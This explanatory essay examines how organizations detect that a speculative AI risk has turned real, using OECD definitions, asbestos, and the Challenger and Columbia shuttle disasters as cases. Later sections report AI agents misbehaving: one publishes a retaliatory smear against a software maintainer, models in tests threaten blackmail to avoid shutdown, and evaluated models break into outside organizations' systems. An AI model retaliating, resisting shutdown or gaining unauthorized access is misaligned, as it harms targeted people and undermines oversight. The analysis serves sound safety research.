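# How Organizations Recognize That a Speculative AI Risk Has Become a Present One

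## What counts as a present risk, and how the delay is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harms ranging from a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match to a market crash set off by a trading program. People argued about some of these harms for years before anyone knew of a real case. Once a real case occurs, the organization responsible for the system may take a long time to notice it, and longer to admit that a danger it had considered a future problem is now a present one.

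An AI risk is speculative as long as people can argue that the harm is possible but know of no real instance. It is present once the harm or the conditions that produce it occur outside deliberate demonstrations. The first instance is the earliest real occurrence, even if no one noticed it at the time. The recognition lag is the time from that first instance until the organization acknowledges it.

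### Hazards, incidents and near misses

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which followed a review of more than 30 legal and technical frameworks. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident. The difference between the two is whether harm has occurred. Perset and Aranda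 note that harm can occur while a system is still being developed, for example when a company trains a model on material in breach of copyright.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both harmful events and near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near harms, while the European Union's AI Act requires actual harm before an event counts as a "serious incident". They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them as a formal part of detecting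 danger.

These choices determine which events can be counted later. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, follows the OECD distinction and includes only records that report actual harm, so it would exclude a break-in that someone stopped before it caused harm.

The hazard category has the opposite problem. It is so broad that the label is little help in judging whether a risk has become present. The OECD runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news reports into incidents and hazards. One of its entries, *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns*, concerns a study in which AI models beat PhD-level virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. The monitor classified the study as a hazard because misuse was plausible, though none had occurred. It would give the same label to an AI program that entered a hospital's network but lost its connection before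 doing damage.

### Four states of a risk

A risk can be at one of four stages. It is argued for when someone has given reasons to expect it. It is demonstrated when researchers have produced the dangerous behavior in a situation built to draw it out. It is occurring unprompted when the behavior appears without anyone asking for it or arranging the circumstances to produce it. At the fourth stage, it is causing harm. A risk stays speculative through the first two stages and becomes present with the first unprompted occurrence, even if that occurrence is a near miss.

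Demonstrations usually take place in a model evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI model can or will do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes the parts. The tester gives the model a task with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt is a trial, and testers run several because a model's output varies between runs. Tests of agents, which are AI systems that use software tools over many steps, also include a test environment of files, programs and accounts that the model can act on. The model reasons, calls a tool, receives the result and continues, changing the environment as it works. A grader, often software, scores the attempt. The transcript is the complete record of the trial, including the outputs, tool calls and reasoning.

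A test's score can differ from what the transcript shows. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked this as a failure, though the model had found the user a better solution. A passing score could likewise hide dangerous behavior. An event during a test counts as a demonstration only if the test's designers set out to produce it. The 2026 incidents in which models under test broke into real systems therefore don't qualify, because no test was meant to touch those systems. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) makes a similar distinction. Sidhu and colleagues report that a model's deception of its own developer can be a reportable event even before it injures anyone, but only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

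One case from February 2026 passes through all four states and shows how hard it can be to tell which one applies. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The agent researched his past work and published a long post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh compared this to Anthropic's tests from the previous year, in which models had threatened to expose an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. He wrote that Anthropic had called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. He knew of no earlier case of such behavior "in the wild" and wrote that the threat was no longer theoretical.

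The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and denied having ordered the attack or read the post before it went up. The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which contained lines such as "Don't stand down" but no instruction to attack anyone. In a follow-up, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written the post while posing as an AI. So even the victim, who had more evidence than most observers get, could only estimate the probability that the event belonged to a given state.

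The harm is uncertain too. Perset and Aranda count damage to a person's reputation as a violation of rights, which would make the post an incident, but Shambaugh himself called the attack ineffectual. Because the post was a public smear rather than blackmail, the case is better evidence that agents will retaliate against people who obstruct them than that the blackmail in Anthropic's tests has spread to ordinary use.

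### The dates that divide the delay

Five dates divide the recognition lag into parts. They are the first instance; the first detection, when somebody notices it; escalation, when the warning reaches people with the authority to stop or change the activity; reclassification, when the organization decides to treat the risk as present and accepts the duties that follow; and public disclosure. If they fall in that order, the lag is a simple sum:

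recognition lag = time to detect + time to escalate + time to classify + time to disclose

Suppose an AI agent wrongly deletes a customer's files on 1 March. An engineer reads the log on 1 May, and a manager who can suspend the product hears of it on 10 May. The company changes its assessment of the risk on 1 July and publishes an account on 1 August. The lag is 153 days: 61 to detect the event, 9 to escalate it, 52 to classify it and 31 to disclose it. Now suppose that in September someone searches the older logs and finds the same failure on 1 December of the previous year. The lag grows by 90 days, all in detection, although the company's conduct after 1 May has not changed.

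That is why the lag can be measured only afterwards. The date of the first instance is often the last of the five to be established, because people rarely search old records for a failure until they know it exists. A published lag is therefore a minimum, since a further search could find an earlier instance. Hazards that nobody has yet recognized have no recorded lag, so an average over known cases excludes them.

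The dates also need not fall in order. A journalist or a customer may make an event public before the company has decided what it is, or even knows about it. The dates can differ between organizations too. Developers build the models and hold the records of their training and testing. Deployers put the models into products or use them in their own work, and may see failures that the developer never hears about. Evaluators, who may be the developer's own staff or an outside group, see what happens in tests. Regulators depend largely on what others report to them.

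Sidhu and colleagues found that laws and standards make developers and deployers mainly responsible for watching for incidents, but no single organization can see every sign of harm. Automatic monitoring is not enough either. In a study they cite of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents. Escalation between countries is even less settled. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for when a national authority should take an AI incident to other governments.

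### Asbestos in Britain, 1898 to 1999

Asbestos is a useful test of the scheme because its history is long and well documented. The mineral resists fire, and manufacturers put it into more than 100 products within twenty years of the start of large-scale mining in 1879. Its dust causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as well as lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. The dates below come from Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in a European Environment Agency collection on early warnings.

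| Date | What happened | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1899 | Nine of ten workers in one factory room die at about thirty, by the survivor's account | Possible first instances of asbestosis |
| 1898 | Factory inspector Lucy Deane reports lung injuries among asbestos workers | First detection; escalation through the inspectorate's annual report |
| 1906 | A doctor, Montague Murray, describes the survivor's case to a government inquiry, which leaves asbestos off its list of causes of disease | Escalation without reclassification |
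| 1912 and 1917 | Factory Department inquiries find too little evidence for further action | Reclassification refused |
| 1930–31 | A government study finds asbestosis in 66% of workers with 20 years' service; dust rules follow | Reclassification of asbestosis |
| 1932 | An investigator reports three asbestosis cases with cancer to the Trades Union Congress | Early detection of the cancer risk |
| 1955 | Richard Doll publishes a tenfold lung cancer risk among long-serving workers | Public disclosure of the lung cancer risk |
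| 1960 | Researchers in South Africa trace 45 of 47 mesothelioma cases to asbestos exposure | Detection and disclosure of the mesothelioma link |
| 1965 | A British study draws on hospital records from 1917 to 1964 | Retrospective review |
| 1969 | New British dust limits take no account of cancer | Incomplete reclassification |
| About 1985 | The government compensates asbestos lung cancer, but only alongside asbestosis | Partial reclassification of lung cancer |
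| 1998–99 | Britain adopts a ban on all asbestos and puts it into force | Action on the whole risk |

The table covers three diseases, each with its own delay, so the 101-year span does not measure how long recognition took. For asbestosis, 33 years passed between Deane's report and the rules of 1931. Most of that time went on classification. Detection and escalation took little of it, because her observations appeared in an official annual report that circulated among politicians. Gee and Greenberg write that officials ignored the women inspectors' early warnings, which nobody had refuted. Bartrip's *Too little too late* describes broad agreement among historians that regulation came long after people understood the hazards.

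Some of the missing evidence would have been easy to get. Murray's patient had told him that he was the only survivor of the ten people working in his room when he joined it. Murray said he had only the man's word for it, and the inquiry did not check, so the true first instance remains unknown. If the patient was right, the first instance came before Deane's report or very close to it, and the lag for asbestosis is longer than 33 years by an amount that nobody can now establish.

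Proving that asbestos caused cancer took decades. The Independent dates the first reports of asbestos lung cancer to the mid-1930s and the accepted proof to 1955, and gives a gap of about 25 years for mesothelioma. The delay was partly biological, because these diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. By the time the harm from one level of dust became visible, factories had usually become cleaner, so manufacturers could reply that the findings concerned earlier, dustier conditions. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna" and trace the argument back to Murray's own evidence in 1906. An AI developer that replaces its models every few months can make much the same reply to any finding about an old model, even though harms from software may appear far sooner.

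Reclassification did not guarantee action either. The 1931 rules covered parts of manufacturing but left out people who worked with the finished product, such as insulation workers, whose exposure was often worse. The authorities brought two prosecutions under the rules between 1931 and 1968. Insurance companies in the United States and Canada were already declining to cover asbestos workers by 1918, 13 years before Britain had any rules on the dust.

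### Recognizing too late and declaring too early

An organization can keep treating a risk as speculative after the harm has begun (a false negative), or declare a risk present when it is not (a false positive). Changing the standard of proof to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

Acting late on asbestos caused great harm. Gee and Greenberg cite a projection of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the European Union over the 35 years after their account. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, although experts had widely accepted the evidence on mesothelioma by 1965. According to a Dutch estimate that Gee and Greenberg report, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion of an expected 67 billion guilders in costs.

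Declaring a risk present too early also does harm. Asbestos protected buildings from fire and went into brake linings that saved lives, and in 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* called it "ludicrous" to outlaw the material in all circumstances. If the warnings had been wrong, a ban would have given up those benefits without preventing any harm. The loss would have been smaller than the defenders of asbestos believed, since substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s and some American oil refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s. But people study asbestos because the warnings proved right, so the case cannot show how many equally confident warnings about other substances proved wrong.

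Declaring an AI risk present too early can keep useful products off the market and lead to rules written around the wrong danger. A false alarm can also make people more likely to dismiss the next warning. The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarizes it, governments must either act on limited evidence and perhaps hold back innovation, or wait for better evidence and perhaps intervene too late. The amount of evidence required need not be the same for a warning label as for a ban.

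The two errors also tend to hurt different people. A company that stops selling a product because of a false alarm bears much of the loss itself, while the harm from delay may fall on workers, customers or strangers. Gee and Greenberg argue that the larger this harm to others, the more likely private interests are to hold back prevention. The profits of Turner Brothers, the British asbestos manufacturer whose workers Doll had studied, peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965, a decade after his findings appeared. In 1994 the company arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims.

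## Why organizations explain away warning signs

Asbestos manufacturers had a financial reason to play down the danger of their product. But organizations also dismiss warnings when an accident would be catastrophic for them, and sociologists have tried to explain why since the 1970s. Much of their evidence comes from official inquiries into disasters, especially the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, which each killed seven people.

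### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner developed his theory of disasters from public inquiries into accidents, first in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) and then in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). *Barry Turner*, a review of his work by Bills, Costello and Cattani (2023), describes the stages of his model. At the start, people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. In the second stage, which Turner called the incubation period, events that conflict with these beliefs accumulate unnoticed. Eventually one event sets off the disaster and the beliefs collapse.

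One of Turner's cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. People in the coal industry expected danger underground, and the National Coal Board had no policy on the stability of its waste heaps. Three years before the slide, the local council had written to the board about the threat to the school, without effect. Turner found that organizations often disregarded complaints from outsiders because their staff assumed they understood the hazard better.

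He also described the problem before a disaster as "ill-structured", meaning that different people know parts of it and nobody has a name for the whole. The inquiry afterwards turns it into a well-structured problem with a cause and a list of remedies, so readers of its report see a much clearer problem than the people involved faced.

### The O-ring record, 1977 to 1986

NASA engineers had noticed, measured and written memos about the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger for years. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, supervised by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each joint between segments was sealed by two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the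 rings.

The first warning came in a 1977 pressure test, before any shuttle flew, when the metal parts of a joint bent away from each other instead of pressing together as engineers had expected. Thiokol did not think this would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable." He drafted two protest memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979, but the commission found no reply to either.

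In November 1981, on the second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. It was the deepest erosion anyone would ever find on a primary ring between booster segments. The damage did not come up at the top-level review before the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. The third and fifth flights showed no damage, and the boosters from the fourth sank at sea.

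By late 1982, more tests had convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint bent. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. The joint no longer met NASA's requirement for a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Many managers still reasoned as if both rings worked. Glynn Lunney, who had run the shuttle program at the time, told the commission he had assumed "there really would be redundancy most of the time".

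In February 1984 the tenth space shuttle flight came back with eroded O-rings in two booster joints. Thiokol's engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. On that basis NASA's Marshall center recorded that the erosion was no obstacle to future launches, although the margin between the two figures was only about 5%. The calculation also made erosion of less than 0.090 inches count as normal because it agreed with a prediction, even though any erosion violated the original design.

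A safety check was making the damage more common. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air between the rings, which could open holes in the protective putty and later let hot gas reach the primary ring. In the first nine flights, when most of these tests used lower pressures, only one joint between segments showed ring damage. After NASA raised the standard pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the missions had ring damage. Both organizations knew of the connection and accepted it because the higher pressure made the check more reliable.

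The shuttle flight of January 1985 launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Hot gas got past primary O-rings and, for the first time, heated a secondary one. Thiokol concluded that cold made this more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but it still judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". An 18-page briefing to the shuttle projects office included the point about temperature. The one-page version presented at the top-level review left it out. That spring Thiokol tested how well the rubber sprang back after being squeezed. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

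In June 1985 inspectors opened a booster from an April flight and found that a primary ring in the nozzle had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The secondary ring had held, with some erosion. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold on flights until engineers resolve a problem or show that it will not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He said that a low-pressure leak check had missed a bad seal, and that testing at a higher pressure would solve this. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, argued to him that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the other joints too.

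The engineers were growing more alarmed. In July 1985, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president that the same failure in a joint between segments could end in "loss of human life". In August, Thiokol and Marshall managers gave headquarters a full history of the erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the repair was unfinished. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the commission he did so because he "was asked to do it". The system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy later called an error.

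On the evening of 27 January, with a very cold morning forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. The managers compared temperatures only for the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. When the flights without damage are included, 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged O-rings, against 4 of 4 at 63°F or below. Thiokol's management overruled the engineers, and Challenger launched the next morning with its joints at about 31°F.

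### How a safe return came to count as evidence

The 24 shuttle flights that had come back safely before that launch were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38% of the time. Even with a 12% chance of disaster per flight, it would happen about 5% of the time. These figures also assume that all the flights were alike, but none of the earlier ones had launched with joints anywhere near as cold as 31°F.

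The sociologist Diane Vaughan published the best-known study of these decisions in 1996. She called the gradual acceptance of anomalies that once counted as warnings the normalization of deviance. Her later essay *System Effects*, which compares the two shuttle accidents, describes three patterns in the information that reached NASA's engineers. Signals were mixed when a flight with little or no damage followed a damaged one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. They were weak when the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur, as with the cold of January 1985. They became routine when they appeared so often that engineers took them as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. The commission's records show erosion, escaping gas or heating at the seals on eight of the nine flights of 1985.

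According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, which added to confidence in the shuttle. In Vaughan's account, nobody needed to break a rule, and staff who had followed every procedure believed they had therefore done all they could for safety. NASA also depended on Congress for money and had a launch schedule to keep. It would stop flights for a clear threat such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay launches for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

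Vaughan's second concept, structural secrecy, explains why senior officials did not step in. Each launch went through several levels of review, and each level relied on the analysis from the one below. The conclusion that the risk was acceptable reached the top with little of the evidence behind it. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. The chief astronaut, John Young, called the joint "the secret seal". Vaughan therefore goes too far in writing that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, and that concealment by individuals cannot account for what happened. But headquarters had received the full history of the erosion five months earlier, along with a recommendation to keep flying, and the commission thought that history detailed enough to require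 action before the next flight.

### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA replaced managers, redesigned the joint, improved its records of anomalies and created a safety office at headquarters. Seventeen years later it lost another shuttle, Columbia, after a similar history. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February.

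The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the problem of foam breaking off the shuttle's external tank to the first flight in 1981. NASA's specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris, yet technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles after that flight. Photographs show foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance problem to fix between flights.

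One of the reforms after the Challenger disaster made it easier to explain away warning signs. NASA had begun to sort anomalies into "out-of-family" problems, which were new, and "in-family" problems, which engineers had seen before and believed they understood. This was meant to focus attention on new problems, so repeated violations of the specifications got less attention because they were familiar. In October 2002, a piece of foam about a foot long came off a shuttle's external fuel tank and damaged a booster. NASA had formally classified every earlier foam loss it knew of from that part of the tank as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next launch. This time managers only assigned a follow-up study, and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights. Columbia was destroyed on the second of those flights.

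A briefing before the first of those flights gave a 99% chance that foam would stay on that part of the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later had NASA review its old images, and NASA found two losses that nobody had noticed at the time. Including those, foam had come off there on about 10% of the flights with adequate pictures.

After the foam hit Columbia, engineers asked for satellite images of the wing. Vaughan recounts that managers refused because they had concluded, without adequate data, that any damage could wait until after landing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this with the eve of the Challenger launch. On both occasions, managers expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. The engineers could not prove it was unsafe, partly because NASA had classified both problems as minor and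 so had not paid for the tests that could have shown they were serious.

Vaughan argues that NASA learned an incomplete lesson from Challenger. The Challenger inquiry mostly blamed managers' decisions and poor communication, and NASA acted on those findings. But the safety offices at its centers still got their money from the programs they were supposed to check. Budget cuts later reduced their staff, and the International Space Station brought new deadlines. Many employees also gained confidence from the reforms, which they believed had made NASA a different organization.

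Vaughan worked on the board's staff and wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, so the board's agreement with her is not independent support for her theory. Her essay also describes a difference between the accidents. Engineers wrote a series of memos expressing concern about the O-rings, but none about the foam. NASA had expected some tile damage and budgeted for repairs, so foam strikes looked like a maintenance matter from the first flight.

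### Organizations that catch weak signals

*Managing the Unexpected* (2001), by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, draws on studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and other organizations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents. It describes five habits of these organizations. Staff treat small failures as possible symptoms of a larger fault. They distrust simple labels and keep asking what a label leaves out. Managers stay close to the work as it happens. The organization practices recovering from errors as well as preventing them. In an emergency, the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

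In one of their examples, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the ship held a ceremony to commend the seaman. Reporting his own mistake had disrupted operations considerably, and everyone aboard saw that the officers thought the report was worth the disruption.

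Many workplaces discourage people from reporting problems. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the record of a 2024 workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School lists other reasons people stay silent, such as a rigid hierarchy and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative.

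NASA had once responded to a debris strike much as Weick and Sutcliffe recommend. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis during a launch in 1988, and Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the robotic arm. After landing, engineers found 707 dents and a missing tile. The commander believed that only a thick metal plate under the gap had stopped the heat from burning through. Fourteen years later the practice had lapsed, and managers did not try to inspect Columbia.

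Weick and Sutcliffe draw on researchers who chose organizations with good safety records and then looked at what those organizations did. Without a comparison group of accident-prone organizations, it is hard to say how much each habit contributes to safety, or whether some of the good records were luck.

### Objections

Any account of missed warnings has to deal with hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of unfamiliar historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those he told which outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the description they thought mattered. Someone reading the O-ring record after the explosion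 also knows the outcome, and so may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took this objection seriously. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Challenger commission, had compared the launches to "a kind of Russian roulette". The board replied that the comparison was possible only in hindsight, since a player of Russian roulette knows that he may die. NASA's managers believed the risk was small, and they were judging it amid many other anomalies on every mission.

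Ray objected in 1977 and Boisjoly warned in 1985, so hindsight did not influence what either man wrote. But it does distort which old memos people choose to read. For a fair test, researchers would have to collect all the warnings that NASA's engineers wrote in those years and count how many proved right.

The theory has a selection problem. Sociologists study Challenger because it exploded, and an organization that tolerated an anomaly for years without harm, or noticed the drift and stopped it, seldom gets a public inquiry. Vaughan acknowledges that less is known about cases where the drift was reversed, and that after Columbia nobody could easily see the accidents NASA's earlier reforms had prevented. The theory is therefore better at explaining how a known disaster developed than at predicting which tolerated anomaly will cause the next one.

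The Columbia Accident Investigation Board almost made a mistake of this kind itself. Five of the seven known foam losses from the critical part of the tank had occurred on Columbia's flights, which looked like a trend that NASA should have spotted. When the board looked more closely, it decided that NASA had probably found more losses on Columbia because it had photographed more of that shuttle's flights. NASA had pictures of that part of the tank from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30.

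The American sociologist Charles Perrow raised a deeper objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts can interact in unexpected ways, and a fault spreads too quickly for anyone to understand what is happening. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow thought that society should abandon the worst of these technologies because better habits cannot remove the danger. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, goes further and rejects the assumption that every failure contains an error someone could in principle have foreseen. His example is the Aloha Airlines jet whose fuselage failed in flight in 1988.

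Neither argument fits the O-rings well. In December 1982 NASA recorded in its list of critical parts that a leaking joint could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Perrow did not regard Challenger as one of his unavoidable accidents. He criticized Vaughan for putting too much weight on culture and too little on power, since managers had overruled engineers who wanted to wait. But his and Downer's arguments do limit what Weick and Sutcliffe's habits can achieve, because attentive staff can catch a signal only if someone knows enough to see what it might mean.

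### How far the theories apply to AI

The most direct application to AI is by Carl Macrae, a British researcher on safety and organizations. His *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) reanalyzed the official investigations of a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Macrae identified structural, organizational, technological, epistemic (what people did and did not know) and cultural sources of risk. Several of Uber's choices had removed protections. The company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had programmed that software to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. It had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, a decision that a study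 of the software alone would have missed.

People who supervise AI may also relax after a run of good results, as NASA did. At the National Academies workshop, David Bates of Harvard worried that people will watch AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's term to companies that let AI products act on unreliable output because nothing has gone wrong yet.

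The analogy is weaker where it depends on a fixed standard. NASA's design allowed no erosion, so the first damaged O-ring was plainly a deviation. Developers train an AI model on data and do not specify each part of its behavior. They may publish rules for how it should act, but they expect it to break them sometimes. When an engineer sees an agent take a step that nobody approved, there may be no agreed limit on how often this can happen before it counts as abnormal. AI is closer here to the foam than to the O-rings, because staff may record the first warning as routine maintenance and never write a worried memo about it.

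AI systems also change much faster than the shuttle's booster joints, which kept basically the same design for 24 flights. People had years to get used to the joints' faults, but a company may replace an AI model within months. That leaves less time to get used to a particular model's faults, but people can carry their confidence over to its successor, which may be able to do things the old model could not. The old model's clean record is then even weaker evidence about the new one than NASA's 24 safe flights were about the next launch.

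AI developers can gather evidence about a failure more easily than NASA could. NASA could inspect a booster only after a flight, and only if it recovered the hardware from the sea. A developer that keeps its logs can search thousands of transcripts for earlier cases of a failure and rerun the same task many times to see how often the failure recurs. Boisjoly had no figures to support his warning about the cold, but an engineer at an AI company could often get comparable figures within days, if someone allows the time and computing power for a problem the company still considers minor.

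## How first instances go unseen in a company's own records

A company can hold a full record of a dangerous event for months before anyone there knows it happened. This was the case in 2026 at Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The transcripts stayed in the company's files until a disclosure by its competitor OpenAI gave staff a reason to look for such events.

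Evaluators can work for a long time without reading their transcripts. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, mostly reports its results as average pass rates, the share of attempts in which an agent solved the task. Grading software can calculate that figure without anyone opening a transcript. AISI's evaluations also produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages of text.

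Few organizations could read all of their agents' transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Many ran to more than 10,000 words, which takes about 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If all of them were that long, one person would need about 4,260 hours, or two years of full-time work, to read them. At the same length, the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July 2026 would take 47 years.

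### Anthropic's search in July 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Staff examined 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. On the first day they found transcripts that suggested a model had done so, and they stopped all of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July they had identified three incidents, in which models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. On 27 July they notified those organizations and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

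The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one test attacked the same organization. The earliest incident was in April. Detecting it therefore took 85 to 114 days, depending on the exact date, and Anthropic needed only six more days to send the notices and publish. Anthropic later changed its explanation of the models' behavior, but that doesn't affect these dates.

None of the three affected organizations warned Anthropic. It had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In one incident, a public software registry's automatic defenses removed a harmful file within about an hour after the model uploaded it, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own search.

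Anthropic's staff also had little reason to look for break-ins, because they believed the test environments had no internet connection. The company writes that neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection before the review. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. If so, people at Irregular may have known about the connection without knowing that Anthropic assumed there was none. That would be a case of Vaughan's structural secrecy, with the information split between two companies and nobody hiding it.

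Anthropic's monitoring, which it had been expanding, focused mostly on the AI agents that its own employees use. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

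A separate lapse at Anthropic had a similar cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had left a safety filter off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had not considered those platforms a possible source of risk. It now rates the risk at that time as "low" rather than "very low", and thinks it more likely that other problems of this kind exist.

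### A fourth incident and a larger scan

In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for a planned review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They found a set of transcripts of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an agentic search in July because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent decides where to look and which records to open, whereas a conventional scan applies the same test to every record. The agent can leave out a whole group of records without anyone noticing. This seems to be how the January incident was missed, since it was in transcripts that the search had not covered. The total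 of 141,006 therefore omitted some runs that it should have included.

The discovery moved the first known instance back from April to January. Staff first identified any of the break-ins on 24 July, so the time from the first known instance to detection grew from 85–114 days to 174–204 days.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity and from the training of its models. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2% of the total. In the second stage, Claude reviewed each flagged transcript. Splitting the work this way makes a huge search practical, because the stage that needs more computation runs on only a small part of the transcripts.

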